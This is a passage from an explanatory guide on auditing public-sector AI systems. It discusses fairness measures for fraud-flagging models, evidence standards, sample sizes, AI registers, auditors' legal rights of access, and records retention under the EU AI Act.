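The model catches *pc* frauds per claim, so it must raise *pc*/*r* flags per claim. A share 1 − *r* of those flags falls on honest people, who make up 1 − *p* of the claims. If *c* and *r* are the same for both groups but *p* isn't, honest claimants in the two groups must be flagged at different rates, unless the model never flags an honest claim or catches no fraud. A more accurate model would reduce both rates, but their ratio would still be 2.25 as long as *c* and *r* stayed equal across the groups. Retraining couldn't bring the ratio below a limit of, say, 1.25 unless *c* or *r* became unequal.

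For example, the agency could cut the urban rate to 6.7% by flagging only 53 honest urban claims. If half of its urban flags were still right, it would catch 53 of the 200 urban frauds (27%), but still 60% of the rural ones. If it somehow still caught 120 urban frauds, 69% of urban flags would be right, compared with 50% of rural flags.

All of this assumes that the fraud rates are real and don't just reflect more frequent checks on urban claims in the past. The auditor can test this by having staff check a random sample of claims from each group.

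DWP's 2025 assessment has a real example of the conflict. The department compared how often the model referred each group and how often those referrals were correct. DWP counted a referral as correct if staff then rejected the request. It described a ratio between groups as "notable" if it fell outside the range 0.80 to 1.25. The model referred applicants under 35 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were more often correct. DWP regards this kind of consistency between the two measures as a good sign. For some other age groups, the model made more referrals but a smaller share were correct. It also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, though its referrals were equally likely to be correct for both. DWP decided to retrain the model to reduce the inconsistencies for both age and nationality.

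The National Audit Office summed up the same analysis as showing that the model over-referred claimants aged 45 and above and non-UK nationals. That is hard to dispute for the older claimants. Non-UK nationals, like the urban claimants in the example, were flagged more often but just as accurately. DWP's figures show no unfairness to them if fairness means that a flag should be equally reliable for everyone, but do suggest a problem if it means that honest people should be checked equally often. Retraining may not solve that problem. DWP warns that a higher rate doesn't show that a group commits more fraud, because fraudsters lie about their circumstances.

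Another possible test is whether the model uses nationality at all. IMA (2026), a UK body that monitors the rights of EU citizens after Brexit, checked this during a visit to DWP and was satisfied that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model. Even without using nationality, the model can still refer non-UK nationals more often.

Auditors sometimes have to choose a measure based on the data available. Holstege and colleagues compared how often the Dutch algorithm classed students from different groups as high risk, partly because the effect on different groups is central to indirect discrimination. They also had little choice, because they had risk scores for 298,882 students but the agency had reviewed only 3,179 cases by hand, so nobody knew whether most of the scores were right.

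### What the auditor can conclude

In the urban and rural example, the auditor can report all four measures and the number of people behind each. If a law or policy specifies a measure and a limit, the auditor can say whether the system meets it. If the agency never chose a measure, or chose one after seeing the results, the auditor can report that as a finding. The auditor might also show that another model would catch nearly as much fraud while flagging fewer honest urban claimants, which would make the current gap harder to defend.

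Arithmetic can't settle whether the difference between 15% and 6.7% is acceptable. Somebody has to decide whether honest people should face more checks because others in their group commit more fraud. That decision about how to share a burden belongs to legislators, to ministers who answer to them, and to courts where discrimination law applies. Holstege and colleagues similarly say that their own statistical tool can't establish unlawful discrimination without experts who weigh the results against the law.

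DWP itself judged it "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using its model. An auditor can test the evidence for that conclusion, such as the one-day delay, and point out what the department couldn't measure. DWP had enough data on only one legally protected characteristic, age, so its assessment can't show whether the model treats people of different races or sexes equally.

### Fixed minimums or judgement by use?

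One way to avoid these arguments would be to set the same thresholds for every agency in advance. Suppose every benefits agency had to show that at least 30% of its flags were right, and that honest people in one group were no more than 1.25 times as likely to face a check as those in another. A legislature could then compare agencies directly, and no agency could pass by setting itself an easy target.

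DWP's record shows why a minimum is attractive. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier internal analysis found "statistically significant" disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality, but that the department had no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. Both statements could be true, because a difference is statistically significant if it is unlikely to be due to chance, and in a large sample even a tiny difference can qualify. Without a limit on the size of the difference, an outsider would struggle to prove the department wrong. The 2025 assessment sets such a limit, but a disparity that exceeds it is only labelled "notable". A minimum is much harder to evade if it also specifies what the agency must do after a breach.

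The case against fixed numbers is strongest when programmes have different amounts of fraud. A model might catch 60% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flag 5% of honest ones. If 20% of a programme's claims are fraudulent, 75% of the model's flags will be right, but if only 2% are fraudulent, about 20% of its flags will be right. The model would meet the 30% minimum in the first programme and fail it in the second, although it is equally good at telling honest and fraudulent claims apart in both.

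The harm from an error varies too. A false flag that delays an advance by a day is a nuisance, but one that suspends someone's rent money for a month could get them evicted. Experts at GAO's forum said that even the definition of fairness may depend on a programme's purpose.

The National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* warns about a fixation on numerical scores, which minimum scores can also worsen. An agency that had to get at least 30% of its flags right could flag only the few most blatant cases and miss most of the fraud.

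These objections are weaker for programmes that resemble each other. A government could reasonably set common limits for models that select claims for the same benefit in different regions, where an error does similar harm and fraud is about equally common. Elsewhere it makes more sense to standardise the procedure, by requiring each agency to write down its measure, its limit, the reasons for both and what it will do if the system falls short before it uses the system. GAO does not say what performance is acceptable, which is easier to defend if agencies do this, because the auditor then has something definite to test.

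An agency can sometimes keep using a system that falls short. One expert at GAO's forum suggested that where tests can't give enough confidence in a system, the agency could rely on it less or supervise it more closely. For instance, the benefits agency could use the model to suggest the order in which caseworkers read files, but require a caseworker to find a separate reason before asking any claimant for documents.

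## What evidence is enough to support a finding?

Managers at the hypothetical benefits agency tell the auditor that 40% of flagged claims prove fraudulent, above their 35% target. If the auditor just repeats the figure, the finding depends on the word of the people under audit, and auditing standards require more evidence than that.

### Quantity and quality

Under GAO's rules, evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it to persuade "a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable". It is appropriate if it passes three tests of quality:

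- Evidence is relevant if it has a logical connection with the issue. A security certificate may help to show that outsiders can't break into the claims system, but it has no bearing on whether the model flags too many honest women.
- Evidence is valid if it is a meaningful basis for measuring the thing in question. A count of rejected claims is a poor measure of fraud if staff also reject claims for missing paperwork.
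- Evidence is reliable if it gives consistent results and others can verify it. If two caseworkers read the same files and disagree about which claims are fraudulent, a fraud count from either of them is unreliable.

More evidence can't make up for a weakness in any of these. If rejected claims are a poor measure of fraud, for example, ten years of them would measure it no better than one month.

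GAO sets no minimum number of documents or interviews. Instead, auditors need enough evidence to persuade a knowledgeable person that their findings are reasonable. They need more and better evidence when there is a greater risk that their conclusions are wrong or incomplete (audit risk), and may need less if the evidence they have is strong. INTOSAI's principles for national audit offices set almost the same test, including the need to persuade a knowledgeable person.

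The wording above appears to come from the 2018 edition of GAO's *Yellow Book*, which the 2024 edition has replaced. The change probably matters little here. PubKGroup's *2024 Generally Accepted Government Auditing Standards (GAGAS) Update* summarises a memorandum from DCAA, the US defence contract audit agency, on the new edition. It describes significant changes to the chapter on quality management, but none that affect how DCAA performs its audits.

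### Who produced the evidence

Auditors sort evidence into three forms. Physical evidence is what they inspect or observe themselves, such as a caseworker handling a flagged claim. Documentary evidence is information that already exists, such as contracts, spreadsheets and database extracts. Testimonial evidence comes from sources such as interviews and questionnaires.

The form matters less than who produced the evidence and how. The auditor at the benefits agency could support the 40% figure in several ways, from weakest to strongest:

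1. A manager states the figure in an interview.
2. The agency's monthly performance report gives the same figure.
3. The auditor counts the case records and finds that staff marked 200 of the 500 flagged claims as fraudulent.
4. The auditor also draws some of those 500 claims at random and checks whether the original documents support what staff decided.

Each step removes a possible source of error. The manager may misremember, the report may contain an arithmetic error, and staff may have marked honest mistakes as fraud.

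GAO gives auditors several comparisons as a guide to judging how reliable evidence is. Evidence from the auditor's own observation or calculation is generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than copies. A knowledgeable and unbiased third party is a better source than managers with an interest in the result. Good controls also make evidence more reliable, so a change log that any developer can edit is less reliable than one that nobody can alter afterwards.

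Auditors can't avoid using information from the agency, so they have to find out what officials did to make sure it was reliable. They may then test the officials' procedures, test the information directly or look for other evidence that confirms it. They can also ask managers to confirm in writing that the information is accurate and complete, but that confirmation is still a claim by management.

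Auditors still have to make these checks when they extract the data themselves. If the benefits agency's database deletes every claim that a claimant withdraws after being asked for documents, the auditor's extract will be missing those claims too. The 40% could then be too high or too low, depending on why people withdrew.

Interviews are still valuable because some facts are never written down. The change log shows that staff lowered the threshold in April, but perhaps only the team leader knows that a minister had asked for more fraud cases. GAO considers testimony more reliable when people can speak freely, which is a good reason to interview a junior data scientist without the team leader present.

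### What each kind of record can prove

GAO's AI framework lists documents and technical artifacts for auditors to collect under each of its practices. They prove different things:

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic plans, risk plans, organisation charts | What managers intended and who was responsible | Whether anyone acted accordingly |
| Meeting minutes | That the responsible people met, and which risks they discussed | Whether staff carried out the decisions |
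| Data provenance records | Where data came from and how staff changed them | Whether the data are accurate |
| Test plans and results | What staff planned to test, and what they reported | How the system handles cases outside the tests |
| Appeals records | Which decisions people contested, how long appeals took and who won | Errors that nobody appealed |
| Predictive models and software code | How a particular version works or responds to test cases | Whether the agency used that version, and what staff did with its output |
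| Operational parameters | Which settings applied, such as the threshold | Whether the settings were sensible |
| Outputs and business rules | What the system did with real cases | Whether it was right |

A provenance record is a history of the data. Experts at GAO's 2020 forum wanted auditors to ask who collected the data, how and for what purpose, and how the data were verified and later altered. They also wanted records of how staff chose and discarded labels, such as "fraudulent" or "honest". One expert observed that developers may drop a case if the people labelling it can't agree. If the benefits agency did this, its model would learn only from clear cases, though the claims that most need a careful decision are often unclear.

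GAO also tells auditors to collect samples of the training data and analyse them statistically, because data from a known source can still be inaccurate.

GAO recommends checking test results against the original test plan. Suppose the benefits agency planned eight tests and reported good results from six. The auditor should find out what happened to the other two, even if all six results are correct. GAO also expects agencies to document their test plans well enough for auditors to reproduce the results.

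Appeals records are unusual because the evidence starts with the people affected, but they can mislead when cases take years to resolve. One expert at the forum worked for an organisation that took five years to resolve disputes, and another reported a seven-year backlog. An agency with a backlog like that could truthfully report very few successful appeals this year because many appeals were still undecided.

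Code can show exactly what a business rule does, but the experts warned that reviewing it takes a long time and needs skills that auditors may lack. One said that such an audit could take up to five years. It is often quicker to run test cases through the model and check whether the outputs stay within limits that the agency set in advance.

Together, the policy, the change log, the missing test results and the outputs would make the finding about the April threshold change hard to dispute, though no single item on the list would support it on its own.

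### From policy to practice

Policy documents are usually the easiest evidence to obtain, and auditors can easily overestimate what they prove. A signed policy proves that somebody with authority approved a rule on a certain date, but auditors need other evidence to show that staff followed the rule and that following it did any good.

The benefits agency's policy might require caseworkers to read the whole file before asking a claimant for documents. To check whether they do, the auditor could start with workload, which GAO lists as evidence about human supervision. Suppose the caseworkers have 600 hours a month for these checks. With the threshold at 70, the system flags 500 claims a month, so they have 72 minutes for each. Lowering the threshold to 60 raises the number of flagged claims to 900 and cuts the time for each to 40 minutes.

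That shows only that the policy is feasible. The auditor could then look at the system's logs. If caseworkers typically had a file open for 90 seconds before they sent the letter, they can't have read it all. The auditor could also sit beside a few caseworkers as they work, although people tend to be more careful when they're being watched.

Even if every caseworker read every file, the policy might not work. If they almost never disagreed with the model, the model may have been very good, or they may have trusted it too much. The auditor could tell which by giving caseworkers some files without the model's result and comparing their decisions.

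Meeting minutes have similar limits. One expert at the forum recommended using them to check that the people on the organisation chart actually meet and do their jobs. Minutes are better evidence of practice than the chart, but a committee can discuss bias every month without ever asking for a test.

A missing policy doesn't prove bad practice either, because staff may test every change carefully out of habit. The auditor could still report the gap, since the habit can disappear when those staff leave.

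### Vendors' reports on their own products

When an agency buys an AI system, much of the documentation comes from the vendor. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studies what such documents contain, using the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about a product's design, data, testing and intended use. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote the form for agencies to give to vendors. More than 300 public bodies use it.

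The researchers collected 39 completed forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two of them independently scored how much information each form gave, using a Center for Democracy & Technology scale from 1 (little or none) to 3 (substantive), and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. They disclosed much less about training data, where 22 forms got the lowest score and another ten got a 2. A vendor might write only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods".

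The evidence on performance was no better. In 21 forms the vendor gave no results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy. Other vendors gave a number but didn't describe the test behind it. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, which would have let others repeat the test.

An accuracy figure like 90% is almost meaningless without details such as how common fraud is. At the benefits agency, 300 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, so a model that never flagged anything would be right 97% of the time.

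The interviews help explain the gaps. Vendors worried that competitors could use public records laws to obtain whatever they wrote. Some had built their products on another company's model and didn't know what data it was trained on. Many saw the form as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. That view was reasonable, because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry.

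Kuehnert and colleagues measured how much vendors disclosed, not whether it was true, so a form with a top score could still be wrong. They sampled voluntary forms from a single coalition, and vendors might tell an auditor more in confidence or if a contract required it. Still, the researchers, who worked closely with the coalition, advised it not to base its planned quality certification on the forms alone. The coalition's own review mainly checks whether the forms are complete.

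Auditors can still use these reports. A vendor's form is good evidence of what the vendor claimed, and of what the agency knew if officials read it before buying. If the vendor left the performance question blank and the agency never tested the product or asked for results, the auditor can report that the agency bought it without evidence that it worked. Vendors have little reason to invent weaknesses in their own products, so an admitted weakness is more credible than a claimed strength. If a vendor writes that its software performs poorly on handwritten letters, the auditor should ask how many of the agency's claimants write by hand.

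A vendor's claim that its product works well needs support from another source, because the vendor has a direct interest in the answer. Although the vendor is a third party, it isn't the unbiased third party described in GAO's comparison. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms to start a conversation, alongside independent audits, pilots and tests.

### A dossier for each system

The agency could also keep its own file on each system from the start. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for every AI system that a US agency uses in an administrative action. The dossier would record the system's purpose, how the agency evaluated and monitored it, and which version was in use. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact, so they would have to keep many dossiers.

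Caputo intends the dossier more for judges than for auditors. A US court reviewing an agency's decision looks at the administrative record, which is the material the agency had before it when it decided. The dossier would extend that record to AI. Caputo also proposes a "material-model-change trigger", which would specify when an update changes a system so much that the agency is in effect amending the rule it applies and must go through a formal process. Under a third proposal, "deference to audit", courts would rely less on an agency's expertise and instead verify that it had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

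The dossier would also help an audit body. An auditor who arrives at the benefits agency in October could use it to see which model was in use in March. Records that staff make at the time are also more convincing than an account they write after the auditor asks for one.

The trigger would need careful wording. If it covered only new model versions, the benefits agency's July retraining might count but the April threshold change wouldn't, even though that change put hundreds more honest people through a check.

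One objection is that agencies already produce too much paperwork. Caputo agrees, citing delay, cost and "defensive documentation" in American government. But if an agency can evaluate a system once and use the results to support thousands of decisions, the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. This is plausible for a stable system. An agency that changes its model or settings every month would have to repeat much of the work.

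Because the dossier would come from the agency under audit, the auditor would also need to check some of its entries against saved settings, outputs and case files. If a good evaluation on file helped an agency win in court, its officials would have a reason to choose easy tests and describe the results favourably.

### How many decisions to check

Checking case files takes time, so auditors usually check a sample. GAO considers statistical sampling stronger than other methods when the sample has to represent all the cases.

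Suppose the auditor draws 300 of the benefits agency's 10,000 monthly decisions at random, checks each against the benefit rules and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the auditor may have been lucky. If a share *p* of all decisions are wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the error rate at which this chance is only 5%, the auditor solves:

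(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

The answer is *p* = 0.0099, or just under 1%. The auditor can therefore report with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Here, 95% confidence means that if the rate were 1% or more, fewer than one sample in 20 would contain no errors. At a rate just under 1%, the agency would still make almost 100 wrong decisions a month.

The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

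| Decisions checked, with no errors found | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If an auditor finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, or 1% for a sample of 300. One error in that sample would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the sample could no longer show that the agency met a 1% limit.

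The top row of the table matters for fairness. Suppose that 20 of the 300 decisions concerned people who had applied on paper. All 20 were correct, but this shows only that the error rate for paper claims is below about 14%. If the sample reflects the whole month, about 670 people applied on paper, and up to 93 of them could have received a wrong decision. The agency would still meet a 1% limit on its overall error rate if every other decision was correct.

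GAO gives auditors several options when important evidence is too weak. They can look for more evidence, in this case by drawing a separate sample of about 300 paper claims. They can narrow the audit's objective so that it no longer covers paper claims, or report the result and explain its limits. They can also consider reporting the weakness itself as a finding, for example if the agency had never checked whether it handled paper claims correctly.

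The 1% figure also depends on several assumptions:

- The auditor drew the decisions at random from a complete list. If the agency left withdrawn claims off the list, the result doesn't apply to them.
- The auditor drew individual decisions. Taking 30 files from each of ten offices would give less certainty, because errors often cluster where staff have misunderstood the same rule.
- The auditor recognised every error. If the checks caught only half of them, the limit would be about 2%.
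- The auditor defined an error and fixed the sample size in advance. Someone who stops checking as soon as the results look good can't use this formula.
- The result applies only to the period and configuration that the sample covers. If half of the 300 decisions came from before a threshold change and half from after it, the auditor has only 150 for the new threshold, and the limit for those is 2%.

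The formula also assumes that the list of decisions is very long. With 10,000 decisions, this assumption makes almost no difference, and any error is on the cautious side.

GAO accepts a targeted selection instead of a random sample if auditors know where the risk is. After the April change, the benefits agency's auditor might look only at claims that scored between 60 and 69, because the old threshold would have let these through. The results would show what the change did to the people it affected, but they couldn't be generalized to other claims.

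If a rule allows no exceptions, one case can be enough to support a finding. If the agency's AI agent suspended a single payment without the required approval, that would show that the control had failed, though not how often.

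## Can auditors find the systems and obtain their code, data and models?

The auditor at the hypothetical benefits agency could sample decisions because the agency had a complete list of them. An auditor examining AI across a whole government needs a list of systems, which may not exist. When the US Defense Department tried to audit its AI around 2018, it had no inventory or even a standard definition of AI, according to FedScoop's *GAO issues AI accountability framework for agencies*.

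### Registers and inventories

An AI register, or inventory, is a list of the AI systems that public bodies use, with a short entry on each. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish one, and Canada released its first federal register in November 2025. The Canadian entries include what each system does, who built it, who uses it and where its data come from.

Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries in the Canadian register and found a good deal missing:

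- Only 42 organisations appear, although the federal government has more than 200. Some of the others may use no AI, but a list of systems can't distinguish them from organisations that use it and were left off.
- About a quarter of the entries (24.4%) don't specify the system's data practices. Many mention only "internal documents" or something similar.
- Few entries explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output. One border agency tool, Fuzzy Search, flags high-risk travellers and goods using 28 banks of personal information, yet its entry has almost nothing on how officers review the flags.
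- Many entries mention no errors or limitations, even for systems that classify or summarise.
- Few entries show a completed Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which Canadian policy requires for systems that help to make decisions about people.

The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool that immigration officials use to process visa and permit applications. Das and colleagues acknowledge that it may be listed under another name. The immigration department says Chinook contains no AI, which could also explain its absence. An auditor studying how software affects visa decisions would miss Chinook by checking only the register. The register's completeness therefore depends as much on how AI is defined as on how carefully people fill in the entries.

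The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* calls the first version of the register a "minimum viable product", which officials assembled from existing sources such as impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions. The register probably omits anything those sources lacked. Das and colleagues studied the entries rather than the systems, so a department may well hold information that its entry leaves out. The register is still a useful starting point for auditors. It shows that 39% of the systems are in production and that outside vendors developed 38.1% of them, and auditors can expect arguments about access to those vendor-developed systems.

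An auditor can test a register by comparing it with another list. Suppose the invented benefits agency has 12 systems on its register. The auditor searches the agency's contracts and invoices and finds ten AI products in use, but only six are on the register, so the register covers 60% of the systems the agency bought. If it also covers 60% of the systems that staff built themselves, the agency has about 20 systems in total (12 ÷ 0.6). The two lists together contain 16, so about four systems are on neither list.

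The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. It is probably also too low, because a tool that an analyst built without a contract or budget is easy to leave off a register. The auditor could look for such tools by reading data protection assessments, checking what runs on the agency's servers and asking caseworkers what software they use. Updates to ordinary office software may also have added AI that no one decided to buy.

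### What the law lets auditors demand

Audit offices in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada have a broad right to records that an agency holds. The three countries differ more in how far that right extends to contractors' records and in what auditors can do about a refusal.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main provision | Title 31 of the US Code, section 716 | National Audit Act 1983, section 8 | Auditor General Act, section 13 |
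| From an agency | Records that GAO's head, the Comptroller General, requires for an audit | Documents reasonably required for a value-for-money examination, with explanations | Free access to information related to the Auditor General's duties, with explanations from officials |
| From a contractor | Records directly related to many negotiated contracts, under separate procurement laws | Only documents in the agency's custody or under its control | No express right to contractors' records, but a power to question people on oath about an account under audit |
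| After a refusal | Formal request, report to the President and Congress, then a lawsuit | No penalty in the section; the auditor can tell Parliament | Report to the House of Commons |

The American procedure has the most steps. The Comptroller General writes to the head of the agency, who has 20 days to reply. If the agency still withholds the record, the Comptroller General can report this to the President and Congress, and can sue 20 days later. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed GAO's suit for records of the Vice President's energy task force, ruling that the Comptroller General had no standing. A 2017 law expressly confirmed the power to sue.

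Canada's Auditor General doesn't have that option. In 1989, after the Auditor General was refused documents about a state oil company's purchase of a competitor, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the proper remedy was to report the refusal to the House of Commons. This can work if members care about the answer, but a majority government may be able to ignore the report.

The British rule on custody and control matters most when a vendor runs the system. If the invented agency were British and its vendor hosted the model, the auditor could demand the contract and the monthly scores the agency received, but could demand the code only if the contract gave the agency control over it. In the United States, a vendor might argue that the code isn't directly related to the contract because it developed the model before signing.

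These laws also predate modern AI, and refer to records, documents or information. A trained model is a computer file, so it is reasonable to treat it as a record. But a right to inspect a file doesn't clearly include a right to run it on the agency's computers, which testing often requires. An audit office could avoid a dispute by agreeing with the agency at the start on how testing will work.

### When agencies refuse anyway

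GAO's *DOGE* (2026) describes what happened when several agencies withheld records. The review covered staff access to government computer systems, not AI, but GAO would use the same statute to obtain an agency's AI records.

President Trump created DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, by executive order in January 2025, and agencies set up their own DOGE teams. GAO spent 18 months reviewing which systems these teams could use at six agencies and whether the agencies enforced their security rules. Four agencies reported that their teams had access to more than 23 systems, some of which held personal information. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs didn't respond.

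Even the agencies that responded gave GAO incomplete information. GAO couldn't determine whether team members could view personal information or change data. The Department of Education supplied signed security rules for five of its six team members. The Securities and Exchange Commission had records of a 2017 background check on one person but didn't confirm that the result was favourable.

Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, reports agencies' reasons for resisting the audit. Three cited pending litigation or "the nature of the information". One of them, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, also complained of an undue burden. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration argued that GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, its senior member from the minority party. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies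 withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, reports that two agencies challenged GAO's authority.

GAO replied that none of these reasons diminished its statutory right. It had routinely obtained similar information, and it must keep records as confidential as the agency's head would have to. NOAA's objection is also hard to sustain under the law, because the Comptroller General can begin an evaluation without a request. GAO still did not get the records in time for its report.

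GAO reached conclusions in two earlier reviews. At a Treasury bureau that handles payments, it found that incomplete controls had led a DOGE team member to fail to secure information properly. At the National Labor Relations Board, it found no evidence that DOGE staff had used the systems they asked about. For the six agencies in the September report, GAO could say only that Congress and the public "lack assurance" that the agencies had protected their data. In an August report, GAO also couldn't verify that all DOGE employees had completed mandatory steps to avoid conflicts of interest (Newhouse, 2026, *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE*).

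A report of missing records may embarrass an agency less than a report of a serious failure, which gives the agency a reason to withhold records. Auditors can weaken this incentive by listing each missing record and what they could not determine without it, as GAO did with the background check.

Other countries' auditors have similar trouble. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of 166 national audit offices in which 44% (46% according to a box in the same publication) reported timely and unconstrained access to the information they needed, down from 70% in 2017. The answers are self-reported, and some offices may be more willing to complain than others, but a fall of this size is difficult to dismiss. Unrestricted access is one of the eight principles of independence that INTOSAI adopted in 2007.

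### Trade secrets

Vendors understandably fear that competitors will see their code. In 2021 GAO's chief data scientist, Taka Ariga, told FedScoop that it would be "detrimental long term" if vendors could use intellectual property to shield their products from scrutiny.

Vendors mainly fear that their code will be published, and an auditor can examine it without publishing it. A legal duty of confidentiality, such as GAO's, therefore addresses much of their concern. The audit office could also agree to inspect the code on the vendor's premises, or let the vendor check a draft report for trade secrets, as long as the vendor couldn't remove findings just because it disliked them.

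Audit laws vary in how far they cover contractors, so the agency should secure access in the contract. It has the most bargaining power before it signs. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments that use a proprietary licence to ensure that the government "retains the right to access and test automated decision systems". The right includes all released versions of proprietary components. It applies when access is necessary for a specific audit, investigation or court case, among other purposes, and is subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The government can also authorise outsiders to review the components.

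The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed moving this clause from paragraph 6.2.5 to 6.2.6 without changing its wording. It also proposed a general duty to obtain and safeguard every released version of the software, whether or not it is proprietary. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The final amendments may differ from the proposal, so an auditor using the clause as a criterion should take its wording and number from the amended directive.

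The clause has limits in both the 2023 version and the proposal. It covers systems and their software but doesn't mention training data. It depends on a "specific audit" or similar need, so a vendor could resist routine monitoring. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive as a whole applies only to systems that help make administrative decisions and that departments developed or bought after April 2020.

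The invented benefits agency could ask its vendor for more detailed terms:

- The vendor delivers every version of the model and its settings, and the agency keeps them.
- The audit body may inspect the code, the training data and the test results, and may run the model with its own test cases.
- The vendor tells the agency before it changes the model.
- The vendor obtains the same rights from its subcontractors.
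- The rights continue for several years after the contract ends.

The fourth term may be the hardest to get, because a vendor may build on another company's language model, and that company may refuse to show anyone its weights. The agency might then get only query access, which lets the auditor submit inputs and see the outputs. A small agency is also unlikely to win concessions from a large technology company by itself, but a central government might. Microsoft supplied 46 of the systems on the Canadian register, so one agreement with Microsoft could give auditors access to many of them.

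If an existing contract has no such terms, the auditor can use whatever the agency holds and ask the vendor to cooperate. The auditor can also report that the agency bought a system it had no right to inspect.

### Personal data

Benefit claims contain people's addresses, bank details and sometimes medical history. Audit offices often have legal authority to see such data, but they should take no more than they need.

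Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the benefits agency's model flags honest women more often than honest men. The agency can supply an extract with six fields for each claim: a code number, the date, the score, whether the system flagged it, what staff found, and the claimant's sex. The auditor doesn't need names or addresses. If a case looks odd, the agency can use the code number to find the original file.

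A smaller extract gives the agency more opportunity to leave something out, by accident or on purpose, so the auditor should write the database query or watch staff run it, and check the totals against a separate source. If the payment system shows 10,000 claims for March and the extract has 9,600, someone needs to explain the missing 400.

Six fields aren't enough to re-run the model, because it uses details such as shared bank accounts and recent changes of address. To re-run it with the full data, the auditor can work in a secure room or over a controlled remote connection, where the data stay on the agency's computers. The auditor brings in the test program and takes out only the results. The results still need care, because a table with one claimant in a category could identify that person.

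Sometimes the agency never collected the data needed to test for bias, as often happens with ethnicity. EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act Simplification Position* says that, under a 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act, developers and users of AI may now process sensitive data without individual consent to detect and correct bias. The European Disability Forum believes this weakens people's rights. Its concern is reasonable, because a database of claimants' disabilities or ethnicity could do harm if it leaked or if officials later used it for something else. An agency could limit the risk by testing a sample and deleting the sensitive data afterwards.

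### Classified systems

Auditors can examine secret systems if they have security clearance and work on approved premises. Canada's Auditor General Act requires audit staff to meet the security requirements of the department they examine and to take any oath of secrecy that its employees take. The audit office can then write a classified report for the few legislators allowed to read it, and a shorter version for the public.

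Auditors also face legal limits. GAO can't sue for records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. But auditors may still have access to material that is withheld from the public. Canada's 2023 directive, for example, told departments to publish the custom source code they owned, except code that processed secret data. The separate right to test proprietary systems for an audit had no such exception.

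Audit offices often have too few people with both the skills and the security clearance to test a system. An office may have two data scientists who could test a neural network, but neither has clearance, and it can't simply hire a university team to help. The office can start the clearance process before it schedules the audit.

### Records that nobody kept

Auditors can't obtain records that don't exist, whatever their legal powers. If the benefits agency overwrote its March model, the auditor can obtain it only if the vendor has a copy. US procurement law doesn't help much, because GAO's right to examine a contractor's records doesn't oblige the contractor to create or keep any it wouldn't otherwise have.

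The remedy is a duty to keep records from the beginning. Canada's 2023 directive requires departments to document the decisions of their automated systems and to safeguard all released versions of proprietary components. The 2024 proposal added complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, in which staff rejected the system's output. Overrides are particularly useful to auditors. If caseworkers at the benefits agency overrode the model in 30% of claims from one district and 3% elsewhere, the auditor would know to examine that district first.

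When announcing an audit, auditors should also ask the agency to stop deleting logs and old versions. Storage costs little compared with trying to reconstruct a lost model, and the request prevents managers from later defending deletions as part of the normal schedule.

### What the EU AI Act gives authorities

The EU's AI Act will require much better records for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. It is less clear whether a model that only selects claims for fraud checks counts as high-risk.

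Providers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation, including details of the system's design, data and testing, and the systems must automatically log events. Those who use the systems, including public agencies, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum is short for an audit. The benefits agency could delete its March logs by the end of September, just before the auditor arrived in October, and still comply. Other laws can require a longer period, and a public agency would do well to set one itself.

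The Act gives two kinds of authority access to this material:

- Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can obtain the documentation and the data that developers used to train and test a high-risk system. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and if tests based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.
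- Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can obtain documentation that they need for their work. If it isn't enough, they can ask a market surveillance authority to organise a test.

The Act doesn't name national audit offices in either group. An audit office would gain these powers only if its government designated it, and that would be awkward because an office that enforced the Act could end up auditing its own work. Leaving audit offices out makes more sense given the Act's purpose. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the law, calls the Act "a product safety legislation at heart", and regulators are responsible for product safety.

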